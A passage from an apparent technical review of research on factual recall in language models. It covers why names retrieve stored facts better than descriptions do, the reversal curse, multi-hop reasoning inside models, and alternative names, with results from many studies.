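*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that models also improved at recall when they were rewarded for correct answers and forbidden to write out any reasoning first. Their scores on single-fact questions rose by a relative average of about 27%. The gain held across three model families, which suggests that the models already stored many of the facts but could not recall them reliably. Neither study compared questions that start from names with questions that start from descriptions.

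### Does reasoning work by trying out names?

A model that cannot go from a description to a name could propose names, recall what it has stored under each, and stop when it finds one that fits the description. This would turn a reverse question into a series of direct questions, and would explain why reasoning helps more with reverse questions than with direct ones.

In the closest test, Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the invented celebrities one by one. This improved its accuracy, but not to the level it reached when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers had put this strategy into the example reasoning they used for training, so the experiment shows that the method can work, but not that models use it by default.

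The reasoning that Gekhman and colleagues collected does tend to list candidate answers. To test whether related facts help only by showing the model the right name, the researchers repeated the priming experiment after removing every extracted fact that mentioned the correct answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still worked considerably better than filler. Trying out the right name may therefore contribute to the benefit, but it does not fully explain it.

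Training for better recall doesn't necessarily produce more checking either. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions, which raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 70.0%. On many of the questions that only the trained model got right, it stated the answer earlier in its reasoning, without working through more steps.

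Proposing names can fail because the model never produces the right name, or because it produces the right name but ranks a wrong one higher. Jeon and colleagues warn of the first failure, noting that reasoning doesn't guarantee access to a fact learned in the other direction.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, provide evidence on both problems from 16 open models of the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, sampled reasoning could also reach 77% of the errors that the token corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. (It counted as reaching an answer if one of 16 attempts was correct.)

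A first token also gives information about the answer. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct start with a wrong one of the same answer type to which the model had given about the same probability. In four models, the correct start led to a more confident continuation 60% to 67% of the time, against 50% by chance. The models could therefore to some extent distinguish correct starts from wrong ones, even when they had been unlikely to produce the correct start themselves.

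This was not enough for the models to find the answer on their own. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, the candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions. But the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer, so the search brought little improvement. The model did not recall facts about each candidate, which is a stronger check than comparing confidence.

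No study appears to have tested whether ordinary reasoning models answer description-to-name questions by proposing names and checking them. Researchers could test this by adapting the deletion experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They would collect description-to-name questions that a model answers correctly only when it reasons, delete either all the candidate names from the reasoning or an equal amount of other text, and have the model answer again. If the model depends on trying out names, deleting them should lower its accuracy more than deleting other text.

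## Which wordings other than the usual name can retrieve a fact?

The experiments so far mostly compared an entity's usual name with a description of it, but many wordings fall between the two. For example, Pelé can also be called Edson Arantes do Nascimento, and Stevie Wonder can be called "the singer of 'Superstition'". Models can find facts through some of these alternatives. A different spelling of the name usually works, while a different name for the same person works less often. Some descriptions also work, particularly when they contain the name of something else.

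### Other names for the same entity

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested alternative names with a dataset called RedirectQA. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader from an alternative title to the main article, such as from "NYT" to "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by type, such as birth name, initialism or misspelling, and the researchers used 33 of these labels. For each of the dataset's 14,672 facts, 13 models answered the same question with the article title and with one or more alternative names.

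These are some of the answers from Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters:

| Question | Name used | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta | DJ | Yes |
| | Jack Back (pseudonym) | actor | No |
| Birthplace | J. M. Coetzee | Cape Town | Yes |
| | J M Coetzee (punctuation) | Cape Town | Yes |
| Sport | José García Castro | baseball | No |
| | Pepillo II (alternative name) | soccer | Yes |

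The last pair shows that the title Wikipedia's editors chose isn't always the name that works best for a model.

All 13 models changed some answers from right to wrong, or the reverse, when only the name changed. Alternative names and abbreviations had the most effect, followed by misspellings and other common errors, then differences in punctuation, capitals and accents. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Long versions of a name caused fewer problems, possibly because they often contain parts of the usual name. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, though there were exceptions. GPT-4o-mini also changed some of its answers.

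A model can fail to retrieve a fact when a question uses an alternative name instead of the usual one. In a preliminary experiment, Nishida and colleagues gave Pythia-12B 14,489 pairs of questions based on the PopQA dataset, with the usual name in one question of each pair and an alternative name in the other. Their counts imply that the model answered 7,106 of the questions correctly with the usual name, but got 2,821 of these (40%) wrong with the alternative name. Of the 7,383 questions it got wrong with the usual name, it got only 608 (8%) right with the alternative.

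The alternative name led to the right answer for 60% of the facts that the usual name could retrieve. Some of these answers may be guesses, since a model can often guess a person's occupation or sport. Some failures may be due to ambiguity, because the alternative names in RedirectQA include surnames and given names, which a model may connect with someone else. The researchers did remove any alternative name that matched the main name of another entity in the Wikidata database.

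The pattern fits what researchers have found inside models, where subject enrichment adds a person's attributes at the last token of the name. "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" both end in "Coetzee", so their vectors at the last token should be similar. "Jack Back" shares no word with "David Guetta", so for the pseudonym to retrieve facts about Guetta, training must either attach those facts to it separately or teach the early layers that both names refer to the same person.

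### Does each name have its own facts?

A model might store facts under "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" separately from facts under "Pelé", or both names might lead to the same facts. If the facts are stored separately, accuracy with the long name should depend on how often that name appeared in training, not on how often "Pelé" did. If they are shared, mentions of "Pelé" should also help.

Nishida and colleagues tested this with ten models whose training text is public. Using a program that links each mention in a text to a Wikipedia entity, they counted how often the text mentions a person under any name (the *entity frequency*) and how often it uses one particular name for that person (the *surface frequency*).

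Famous people have high counts on both measures, so simple correlations can't separate the two effects. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations. If E is the logarithm of the entity frequency, S the logarithm of the surface frequency, A the accuracy and ρ an ordinary correlation, the partial correlation between E and A is

ρ(E, A | S) = (ρ_EA − ρ_ES ρ_SA) / √((1 − ρ_ES²)(1 − ρ_SA²)).

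This measures whether people with more mentions overall get more correct answers than the frequency of the name in the question would predict. Swapping E and S gives the separate contribution of that name's own frequency. For Pythia-12B, the results were:

| Name in the question | Entity frequency, allowing for the name's own | The name's own frequency, allowing for the entity's |
|---|---|---|
| Usual name | 0.148 | −0.009 |
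| Alternative name | 0.146 | 0.064 |

Entity frequency made a positive contribution in all ten models, for both usual and alternative names, so mentions of a person under one name seem to help when a question uses another. The frequency of the alternative name itself also made a significant contribution in eight of the ten models. Nishida and colleagues conclude that access to facts depends partly on which name is used, since changing the name changes many answers, but is not tied to a single name.

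The correlations are weak, however. A partial correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the variation in accuracy left after controlling for the other frequency. The counts also depend on a program that sometimes misses a mention or links it to the wrong entity. If the program miscounts an unusual name, the entity's total may partly make up for the missing information, which would make facts look more widely shared across names than they are. Entity frequency still contributed when the researchers excluded alternative names with ten or fewer mentions.

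They also asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same thing, for example whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. It accepted 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones, an average of 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may therefore share facts between names without being able to confirm that the names refer to the same thing. But Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions and may just be bad at yes/no questions.

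### Indirect questions that still contain the name

A question can also use the usual name but ask for the fact indirectly. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Germany?" with short scenes. In one, Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, and the model must name the city. They tested nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 1,742 facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

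Although the study is about indirect reference, every scene names the entity that the fact is about ("Germany"). The study therefore tests whether a name can still retrieve the fact when the question isn't directly about the named entity, and doesn't test descriptions.

The name usually still worked. Across the nine kinds of fact in English, the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) averaged 80% on direct questions and 75% on scenes, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 84% on both. Scores dropped more on some kinds of fact. Gemma 3 12B fell from 92.6% to 80.4% on capitals, and the smallest Llama fell from 60.0% to 35.4% on people's native languages when the questions were in Arabic. Scores on continents changed little, perhaps because there are so few possible answers.

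Liu and colleagues also varied the traveller's name. They tried invented names that did not appear in large collections of web text, and then common real names from each language. The choice made no consistent difference. This is expected if the model uses "Germany" as the key, because the traveller's name carries no information about the fact.

These results agree with the earlier evidence that retrieval depends on both the name and how the question uses it. For the larger models, at least in English, the indirect wording mostly reduced recall only slightly.

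### Descriptions that contain another name

"The singer of 'Superstition'" describes Stevie Wonder by naming one of his songs. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can go from the song to Wonder and then from Wonder to his mother. Researchers call this a *two-hop* question and the unnamed person in the middle the *bridge entity*.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for these two steps in Llama 2 models of three sizes, using 45,595 prompts. They converted the vector at the end of the description into word probabilities and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they changed the song to "Thriller" and measured that probability again. If the model ignored the song, the original prompt should give the higher probability half the time. At the best layer,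 the original prompt gave the higher probability in 71% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion one. Changing "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of" had a similar effect, so the models were using both the song and the relation.

To test the second step, Yang and colleagues adjusted the vector to make Wonder's name more probable and checked whether the model's prediction became more like its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models were better at identifying the person but no better at using the result.

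Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced where models carry out the steps. They used *Patchscopes*, which copies an internal vector into a separate prompt designed to make the model write out what the vector represents. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they copied the vector at "Imagine". Across six models with up to 70 billion parameters, this revealed the bridge entity (here John Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases.

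In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the steps for correctly answered questions ran as follows:

1. The bridge entity first became readable at the last token of the song title, on average around layer 9. The words "the performer of" come before the title, so attention can combine them with it there.
2. Attention then carried information from the title to the end of the prompt, mostly in the early and middle layers.
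3. The final answer, Yoko Ono, became readable at the last token around layer 13 or 14.

When the model got the answer wrong, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later on average. This supports the concern that a model may identify a described person too late for its early layers to add facts about them. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both of the separate facts. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one so the model could process it again. This could correct at least 32% of the failures in every model, and up to 66% in one. They counted a question as corrected if any combination of layers produced the right answer, so these percentages show how much the method could recover with the best choice of layers for each question.

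### What the second step needs

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) studied three Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on changed facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact at least 97% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that used it as a first step, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. They correctly answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions that relied on the original facts.

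The problem was in the vector at the end of the description, "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. Shi took this vector from near the end of the network in Qwen2.5 7B and compared it with the vectors the model forms when it reads the names of the old and new countries. In 62% of the questions, it was still closer to the old country's vector. The model had learned to produce the word "Japan" as an answer, but its representation of the description had barely changed.

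Shi then replaced the vector at the description with the one the model forms at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on how the fact had been taught. Using the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy in any of the models. A similar replacement in models that had not been taught new facts helped in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones.

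A description can therefore retrieve further facts about an entity if the model converts it early enough into a representation like the name's. In the one-fact memory, this means turning the description's vector d into a vector close to the key k. The question does not have to contain the word "Japan", because the later layers respond to the internal pattern that the word normally produces.

Models often fail to make this connection. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which the model retrieved the bridge entity correctly but its upper layers often did not use it.

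But a right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. It may have seen the song title and the mother's name in the same document and learned to connect them directly. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the title or without the relation. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, went further and excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

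More recent models are better at such questions. Redwood Research asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and had them answer immediately, without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, while the older Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. On three-hop questions, the scores dropped to 34% and 7%.

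Descriptions of this kind fit name-anchored recall because they give the model a name to start from, such as the song title "Superstition". The model retrieves the singer as a fact about the song if training has stored a link from the song to the singer, which is likely for a well-known song. Without such a link, a name in the question doesn't help, as the case of Tom Cruise's mother showed.

Many descriptions in the reversal experiments contain names. "Director of Titanic and Avatar" gives a model two film titles that could lead it to James Cameron. A model that identifies a celebrity from such a description might not be able to do so without the names.

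### Descriptions without any name

People also describe things when they can't name anything closely connected with them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a competition for search systems. Some were written by assessors from NIST, the US standards agency, who had recognised a picture but could not remember the name. One assessor described an actor who appears in casino commercials and is one of the few men on a talk show with several women. The assessor mentioned Whoopi Goldberg, but only to say that it was probably not her show. The answer was Jerry O'Connell. The competition measured how well systems could find the right page among 6.4 million Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't show whether a language model could recall O'Connell from its weights.

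The closest evidence from inside models concerns ordinary objects rather than people. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small open models descriptions of 200 things with common names. The prompts included objects such as a hammock and a teapot, and ended with "called", so the model had to supply the noun. SmolLM2-1.7B named 148 of the objects and Phi-3-mini named 138, but Qwen2-0.5B named only 30. The two larger models could therefore often retrieve a name from a description alone.

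Cárdenas Piepereit then examined the vector at "called", just before the model would produce the noun. The first test compared it with the vector that the model forms after reading the noun itself. The noun competed with ten others that were about equally familiar to the model. It scored 1 if it was the most similar, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third and so on. Guessing would give an average of

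(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 0.27.

The second test used Patchscopes with the same scoring. In the third, Cárdenas Piepereit copied the vector into a prompt with no useful description and measured how much more probable the correct noun became than when the vector came from a description of a similar object. The gain is in natural-logarithm units, where 0.7 means the noun was about twice as probable.

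| Test | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini | Expected without information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the noun's own vector, best layer | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes, best layer | 0.287 | 0.351 | 0.298 | 0.27 |
| Gain from copying, halfway through the layers | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Gain from copying, three quarters of the way | 0.70 | 0.81 | 4.28 | 0 |

The similarity scores are high, so a description without a name can bring a model close to the internal pattern that the name produces. Patchscopes yielded almost nothing, though it had worked for Biran and colleagues, who used larger models and descriptions that contained a name. Copying the vector from the middle layer had no useful effect, but copying it from a later layer did.

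(Copying the vectors at every word of the description had a much larger effect in the middle layers. That is close to giving the model the whole description, so it reveals less about whether the model has already worked out the noun.)

In the models that Hochman and colleagues studied, a name had usually received all the enrichment it needed within the first quarter of the layers. In the small models that Cárdenas Piepereit studied, the information that identifies the object seems to reach the end of the description much later. This is early enough to produce the noun, but may be too late to retrieve another fact about the object. Cárdenas Piepereit did not ask the models for further facts, so this is only an inference from two sets of experiments on different models.

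The three models had learned to represent quite different descriptions of the same object in a similar way. Each of the 200 objects had a second description that shared few words with the first. Cárdenas Piepereit averaged the vectors over each description and looked for the matching pair among all the objects. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, the models' middle layers scored 0.70, 0.84 and 0.86. Matching the descriptions by the vectors of their individual words, before any processing, scored only 0.26 to 0.33.

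The models also failed to name some objects whose descriptions they could pick from four options when given the noun (65 for Qwen2-0.5B, 33 for SmolLM2 and 39 for Phi-3-mini). They failed both tests on far fewer objects (27, 5 and 6, respectively). This resembles the advantage of asking by name, but the difference could arise because choosing from four options is easier than producing a word.

### Why common nouns may be easier than people

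Descriptions work relatively well for retrieving common nouns. Dictionaries, encyclopedias and crossword clues define these nouns, often with the definition first, so training can store direct links from many wordings to the noun. The features in a description can also be informative enough to identify the object without a stored definition. Someone who had never read a definition of "hammock" could still work out the word from texts in which people hang hammocks between trees and sleep in them.

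A description of a person often identifies them by a single arbitrary fact. Nothing about composing an underwater symphony suggests the name Uriah Hawthorne, so a model must have learned that link, and it may have seen the fact only once or only with the name first. Obscure people are the hardest case because few documents describe them in other ways.

No study appears to have repeated these measurements with descriptions of people that contain no name. The results for nouns show that a description without the name can produce a pattern like the one a name produces, but not how often this happens for people. The models were also very small, and AI agents wrote most of the descriptions, which may differ from those a person would write.

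### Which form of the claim survives?

A wording other than the usual name can retrieve a fact in at least two ways, so it is too strong to say, as a general rule, that a description gives a model "no matching key". Training can link the wording to the fact directly, as it did for the facts that models learned with the description first. The early layers can also turn the wording into a pattern close to the one that the name produces. Both may help with descriptions of common objects.

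These results are all consistent with a weaker claim, that a name is usually the most reliable way to retrieve a fact and other wordings work only as far as training has provided one of these routes. This explains why dropping the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee" doesn't hurt recall, while a pseudonym that shares no words with the usual name may fail. It also explains why the fine-tuned models could not name Daphne Barrington when given her film, whose title they had seen only after her name.

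If this version is right, descriptions should work worst when the person is obscure, the description contains no other name, and the question asks for a further fact about that person.

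## Is the cause the name itself or the order of the training text?

Language models may recall facts reliably from a name only because writers usually put the name first. If so, any other phrase in that position would work just as well. This order account explains the results of open-ended questions well, but it does not easily explain the results of multiple-choice questions.

### Training strengthens links in one direction

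Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out what next-token training does to a transformer with a single layer. Their sentences have three tokens: an entity A, a relation such as "is the parent of", and a second entity B. For such sentences, the model reduces to a table of numbers Y, with a row for each token that can come first and a column for each token that can come last. The probability of B is

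p(B | A, relation) = exp(Y_AB) / Σₓ exp(Y_Ax),

where x runs over all M tokens in the vocabulary. Training on the sentence changes each entry according to its effect on the logarithm of this probability:

- Y_AB rises in proportion to 1 − p(B | A, relation).
- Every other entry Y_Ax in the same row falls in proportion to p(x | A, relation).
- Entries in all other rows stay the same because they do not appear in the formula.

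To name B's parent, the model needs the entry Y_BA, which is in row B. If the table starts at zero and no training sentence begins with B, that row is still all zeros after training, and the model gives every token the same probability, 1/M. Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above 1/M in the reverse direction, even if the training text contains many other pairs in both orders.

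A table with separate rows treats all tokens as unrelated, but the vectors in real models overlap. The paper therefore also analyses a model in which the score for token y after token x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights. A training step on this pair adds roughly a multiple of x yᵀ to Θ, much like storing a pair in the one-fact memory described earlier. If both vectors have length 1, the forward score rises by that multiple and the reverse score rises by (x · y)² times as much. If the match x · y is 1/64, which is typical of random vectors with 4,096 entries, the reverse score would rise by about 1/4,096 as much as the forward score.

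To check the theory on a deeper model, the researchers trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. The network did no better than a random guess among all tokens when tested on the missing order of the 60 pairs.

The proofs cover only single-token entities and a one-layer model whose prediction depends on the entity alone. Such a model could not use the fact that "parent" and "child" are inverse relations, even if the training text made this obvious. Whether a model can reverse facts also depends on the rest of the training text. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer model can do so if training adds statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

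The theory does not distinguish names from descriptions. A and B are interchangeable in it, so it predicts the same failure whichever of them is the name.

### Word order in large pretrained models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a similar asymmetry in pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An *influence function* estimates how adding a particular text to the training set would change the model's probability of a chosen answer. In simplified form,

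influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ t,

where g is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, t is the same gradient for the training text, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The influence is large when learning the text would move the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable.

The researchers looked for the training texts that most influenced the answer "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". These consistently mentioned the presidency before the name. To test the effect of order, the researchers wrote their own texts about a fictional leader, Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a text changed its influence little as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell considerably, and deleting the presidency from the text did not change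 the influence that remained. The remaining influence therefore came from the name "Zorald Pfaff" alone, not from its link to the presidency.

The same result held for a fictional substance, "Gleem", made of "hydrogenium and oxium". The prompt gave the name and asked for the composition. Texts that put the composition before the name had less influence, and removing "Gleem" from them made almost no difference. A name in the prompt therefore did not help when the training text put it after the composition.

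The effect extends to translation. In one example, English sentences followed by their Chinese translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Chinese translation. When the Chinese came first, the influence was 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the cause is that models process earlier words and predict later ones in different layers. The lowest layers begin processing the words already read, while the top layers form the detailed prediction of the next words. Training therefore changes how the lower layers represent George Washington when his name comes first, but how the upper layers predict his name when it comes last. Layers do not share weights, so what the model learns in one set of layers does not carry over to the other.

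Influence functions describe only small changes around a model's final weights. The researchers warn that this method could miss a more complex process by which a model learns to generalise across word orders during training. They also included only the MLP weights and searched only part of the pretraining text.

### Finding people by their attributes

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the uncertainty about pretraining text by training models from scratch. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Every biography began with the person's name. The researchers then trained the models on half of the people to name a person from their attributes, and tested them on the other half.

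Accuracy was close to zero, even when a question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It stayed close to zero with larger models and with biographies of up to 5 million people. In some versions, each person had five biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. The models still failed, even though an attribute in the first sentence now came before the name in the second.

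They improved only when some attributes came before the *first* mention of the name. This is probably because a model that has already read the name can predict the next mention by copying it, so it does not need to learn a link from the attributes to the name. If so, what matters is the order in the whole document, and counting how often a name comes first within a sentence can be misleading.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that even when a question names the person, recall can depend on the order in which the model learned the attributes. A model trained on biographies that always gave the employer before the place of work could give both in that order, but often failed when it had to give the place first. In other tests, models that could give a person's full date of birth had trouble giving only the year, which came last in the date.

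Order also matters in tasks that don't involve recalling people. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time.

### When both entities have names

One can isolate the effect of order by teaching a model facts that link two names. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with invented families and friends in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on texts that included statements such as "A is the father of B", where A and B are full names. For most families, the texts also stated the inverse, "B is the son of A", but for 500 test cases they gave only one of the two statements.

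The researchers wanted to know whether models fail at reversal because they don't understand that "father" and "son" are inverse relations, or because the question reverses the order of the names. Two questions about "A is the father of B" separate these possibilities:

| Question | Answer | Requires the inverse relation? | Reverses the order of the names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | No |
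| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Yes |

With suitable training, accuracy exceeded 95% on questions of the first kind but was far lower on the second kind, although these only ask for what the text states. Symmetric relations such as friendship showed the same gap. If A is B's friend, then B is A's friend, so the gap is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of inverse relations. The gap nearly disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, and for a diffusion model, which does not generate text from left to right.

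The high score on the first kind of question doesn't prove that the models understood the relation, because a model could get the right answer by producing whichever name usually follows A. With 2,000 training families, the models answered these questions well but could hardly apply the same rule to new people in a prompt. They needed more families and more varied wording to do that. With 10,000 families and ten versions of each family's paragraph in the training text, they completed 95.0% of new examples of inverse relations, compared with 13.5% when the text had only one version.

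The result about order still holds. Every question contained a name and every answer was a name, yet the models did well in one direction and badly in the other. Order alone can therefore cause reversal failures. The researchers did not test for this gap in models that had already been through ordinary pretraining.

### What order alone does not predict

The order of the training text does not explain why Lin and colleagues found chance-level multiple-choice scores on facts whose training text put the description first. The clearest evidence comes from questions that follow the training order, where the question contains the part of the fact that came first in training and the options contain the part that came second. Llama 2 7B scored 65.3% on these questions when they gave a name and 26.8% when they gave a description.

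When models had learned a description after a name, they chose the right description in about two-thirds of cases or more. This counts against one defense of the order account, which blames the answer format for not letting the model continue straight from the description to the name as it did in training. The explanation by Grosse and colleagues suggests that the format could cause the failure if the name is available only as a prediction in the upper layers. It may then arrive too late for the attention heads that select an option, which are mostly in the middle layers. But a description learned after a name should then arrive too late as well, and the models should have failed to choose it.

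The format can therefore explain the difference only if models also process names and descriptions differently. Subject enrichment would be one such difference if it makes facts available at a name, but not at a description, before the model selects an option.

A preference for starting from names explains the low score more directly. But that preference can't be absolute, because three of the four models tested with written recall rose above chance on the same kind of question. A combination of the two explanations fits the results best.

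### Does a model recognise the name it predicts?

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that order is not the root cause either. *Binding* is a term from cognitive science for combining separate pieces of information into a single representation. In their view, a model has one representation of a person when it reads the name and another when it predicts the name, and does not connect the two, so what it learns in one role is unavailable in the other. This resembles the division between lower and upper layers that Grosse and colleagues proposed, but Wang and Sun tested whether models could reverse facts without such a division.

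They first removed names and gave each entity and each relation a single vector. For one set of entities, the training data contained both directions of every fact, and the models learned six pairs of inverse relations from it. For a second set, the data contained only one direction, and the models had to predict the other. The score was the average of 1/rank, so a model would score 1 if it always ranked the right entity first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. Ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers, trained with an ordinary objective, scored between 0.81 and 0.98, so learning a fact in one direction does not make reversal impossible.

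When the researchers gave the entities names, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Each name had a first and a last token, and ten entities shared each token, much as real people share first names and surnames. Changing the number of layers did not help.

The success without names seems to contradict the 24-layer experiment by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in which each entity was also a single token. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Wang and Sun taught the inverse relations with at least 2,500 entities, compared with 140 pairs in the other study, and trained for 3 million steps. They also reported the best test score from any point in training, which makes the results look somewhat better. Still, the theorem for one-layer models evidently does not describe everything a trained transformer can do.

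Wang and Sun propose a second cause, which they call *entanglement*. A model forms the vectors for different people with the same weights, so learning about one person can disturb what it has stored about another. Suppose that a and b are the vectors for two people, and α and β are the activity levels of the MLP units that produce them. One training step with step size η changes a by

Δa = −η (α · α) ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b,

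where L is the loss. The first term is the change that the model needs to make to a. The second is a side effect of learning about b, and it grows with the overlap between α and β. Similar names tend to activate the same units, so "Daphne Barrington" and "Daphne Hargrove" would interfere with each other more than two names without a common part.

To test both ideas, the researchers built a model that predicts the vector its own lower layers would form on reading the next name, rather than the name's tokens. This forces the two representations to match. The model could reverse many facts, though it did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared each part of a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps names separate made the results much better. The memory layer did not help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that the disconnected representations are the main obstacle.

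These designs depend on the researchers knowing where in the network an entity's vector forms. The memory layer also assumes that each entity has exactly one name, and Wang and Sun note that this would hinder learning when several expressions refer to the same thing. They did not test descriptions as alternative ways of referring to an entity.

Their account suggests another explanation for the multiple-choice results. For a description-first fact, the model recalls a name in the trained direction and must match it with a name in the prompt. It can't do this if the "Uriah Hawthorne" it predicts isn't connected to the "Uriah Hawthorne" it reads. For a name-first fact, the model recalls a description and has to match that instead. Descriptions consist of ordinary words, which the model knows well from pretraining, and even a partial match might be enough to choose among four options. The difficulty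 of matching new names would then explain the failures, without assuming that names are better keys for recall.

This would explain all four multiple-choice scores in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. It fits less well with the scores after written recall. A model that has written down a name can easily find it in the list, so its accuracy should be close to its open-ended score. The four models tested had open-ended scores between 85% and 94%, but the highest score after written recall was 47.8%, so the options must also have interfered with recall.

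An experiment with two names could distinguish between the explanations. The training text would say that Daphne Barrington married Uriah Hawthorne, always in that order. The question would then ask whom Barrington married and offer four names to choose from. If models are good at recalling facts from names, they should usually choose Hawthorne. If they have trouble matching a new name they have recalled to the choices, they should score about 25%, even though the question starts from a name.

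### What counts as a name?

Models might recall facts better from names than from descriptions simply because names are shorter. To test this, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of their fictitious celebrities with ones such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third". The new names averaged 21.8 tokens, slightly longer than the descriptions. The table shows the multiple-choice scores as percentages, with the change from the original names in brackets.

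| Model | Name-first, name → description | Name-first, description → name | Description-first, name → description | Description-first, description → name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.7 (−10.6) | 51.7 (−13.1) | 25.3 (−2.9) | 28.2 (+1.4) |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0 (−5.8) | 57.2 (−13.1) | 25.9 (+0.4) | 23.0 (−4.8) |

Long names reduced the advantage of name-first facts from 37–43 percentage points to 24–35, so length may account for part of the advantage, but most of it remained. The long names still consisted of familiar first names and surnames with capital letters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model responds to these features or to the fact that each name always identifies the same person.

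In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues taught five models about invented novels. One title-first example says that the book "Nebular Deceit" recounts the inauguration of the first president of a Mars colony. A plot-first example says that the emergence of a new form of music based on quantum algorithms provides the foundation for "Nova Dominion". Each group had 30 books, with 30 wordings of each fact. As with people, all the models could use only the title-first facts to answer multiple-choice questions. They scored slightly lower than they had on the celebrities, which the researchers attribute to unnatural sentences produced by inserting titles and plots into fixed templates.

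The effect is therefore not limited to people. But if titles can act as names, the thinking bias is harder to reconcile with the multiple-choice example. The description of Uriah Hawthorne contains the title "Abyssal Melodies", which came before his name in the training text. A model that tends to start from names could start from the title and recall Hawthorne in the order it was trained on, yet it chose someone else.

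The title may be a weak key because it is only part of a longer description, or the names of the four candidates may draw the model's attention away from it. Comparing scores on descriptions with and without a title would help decide between these explanations. Lin and colleagues did not report those scores separately, and the comparison would need a larger dataset than the 30 description-first facts.

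### Where could a preference for names come from?

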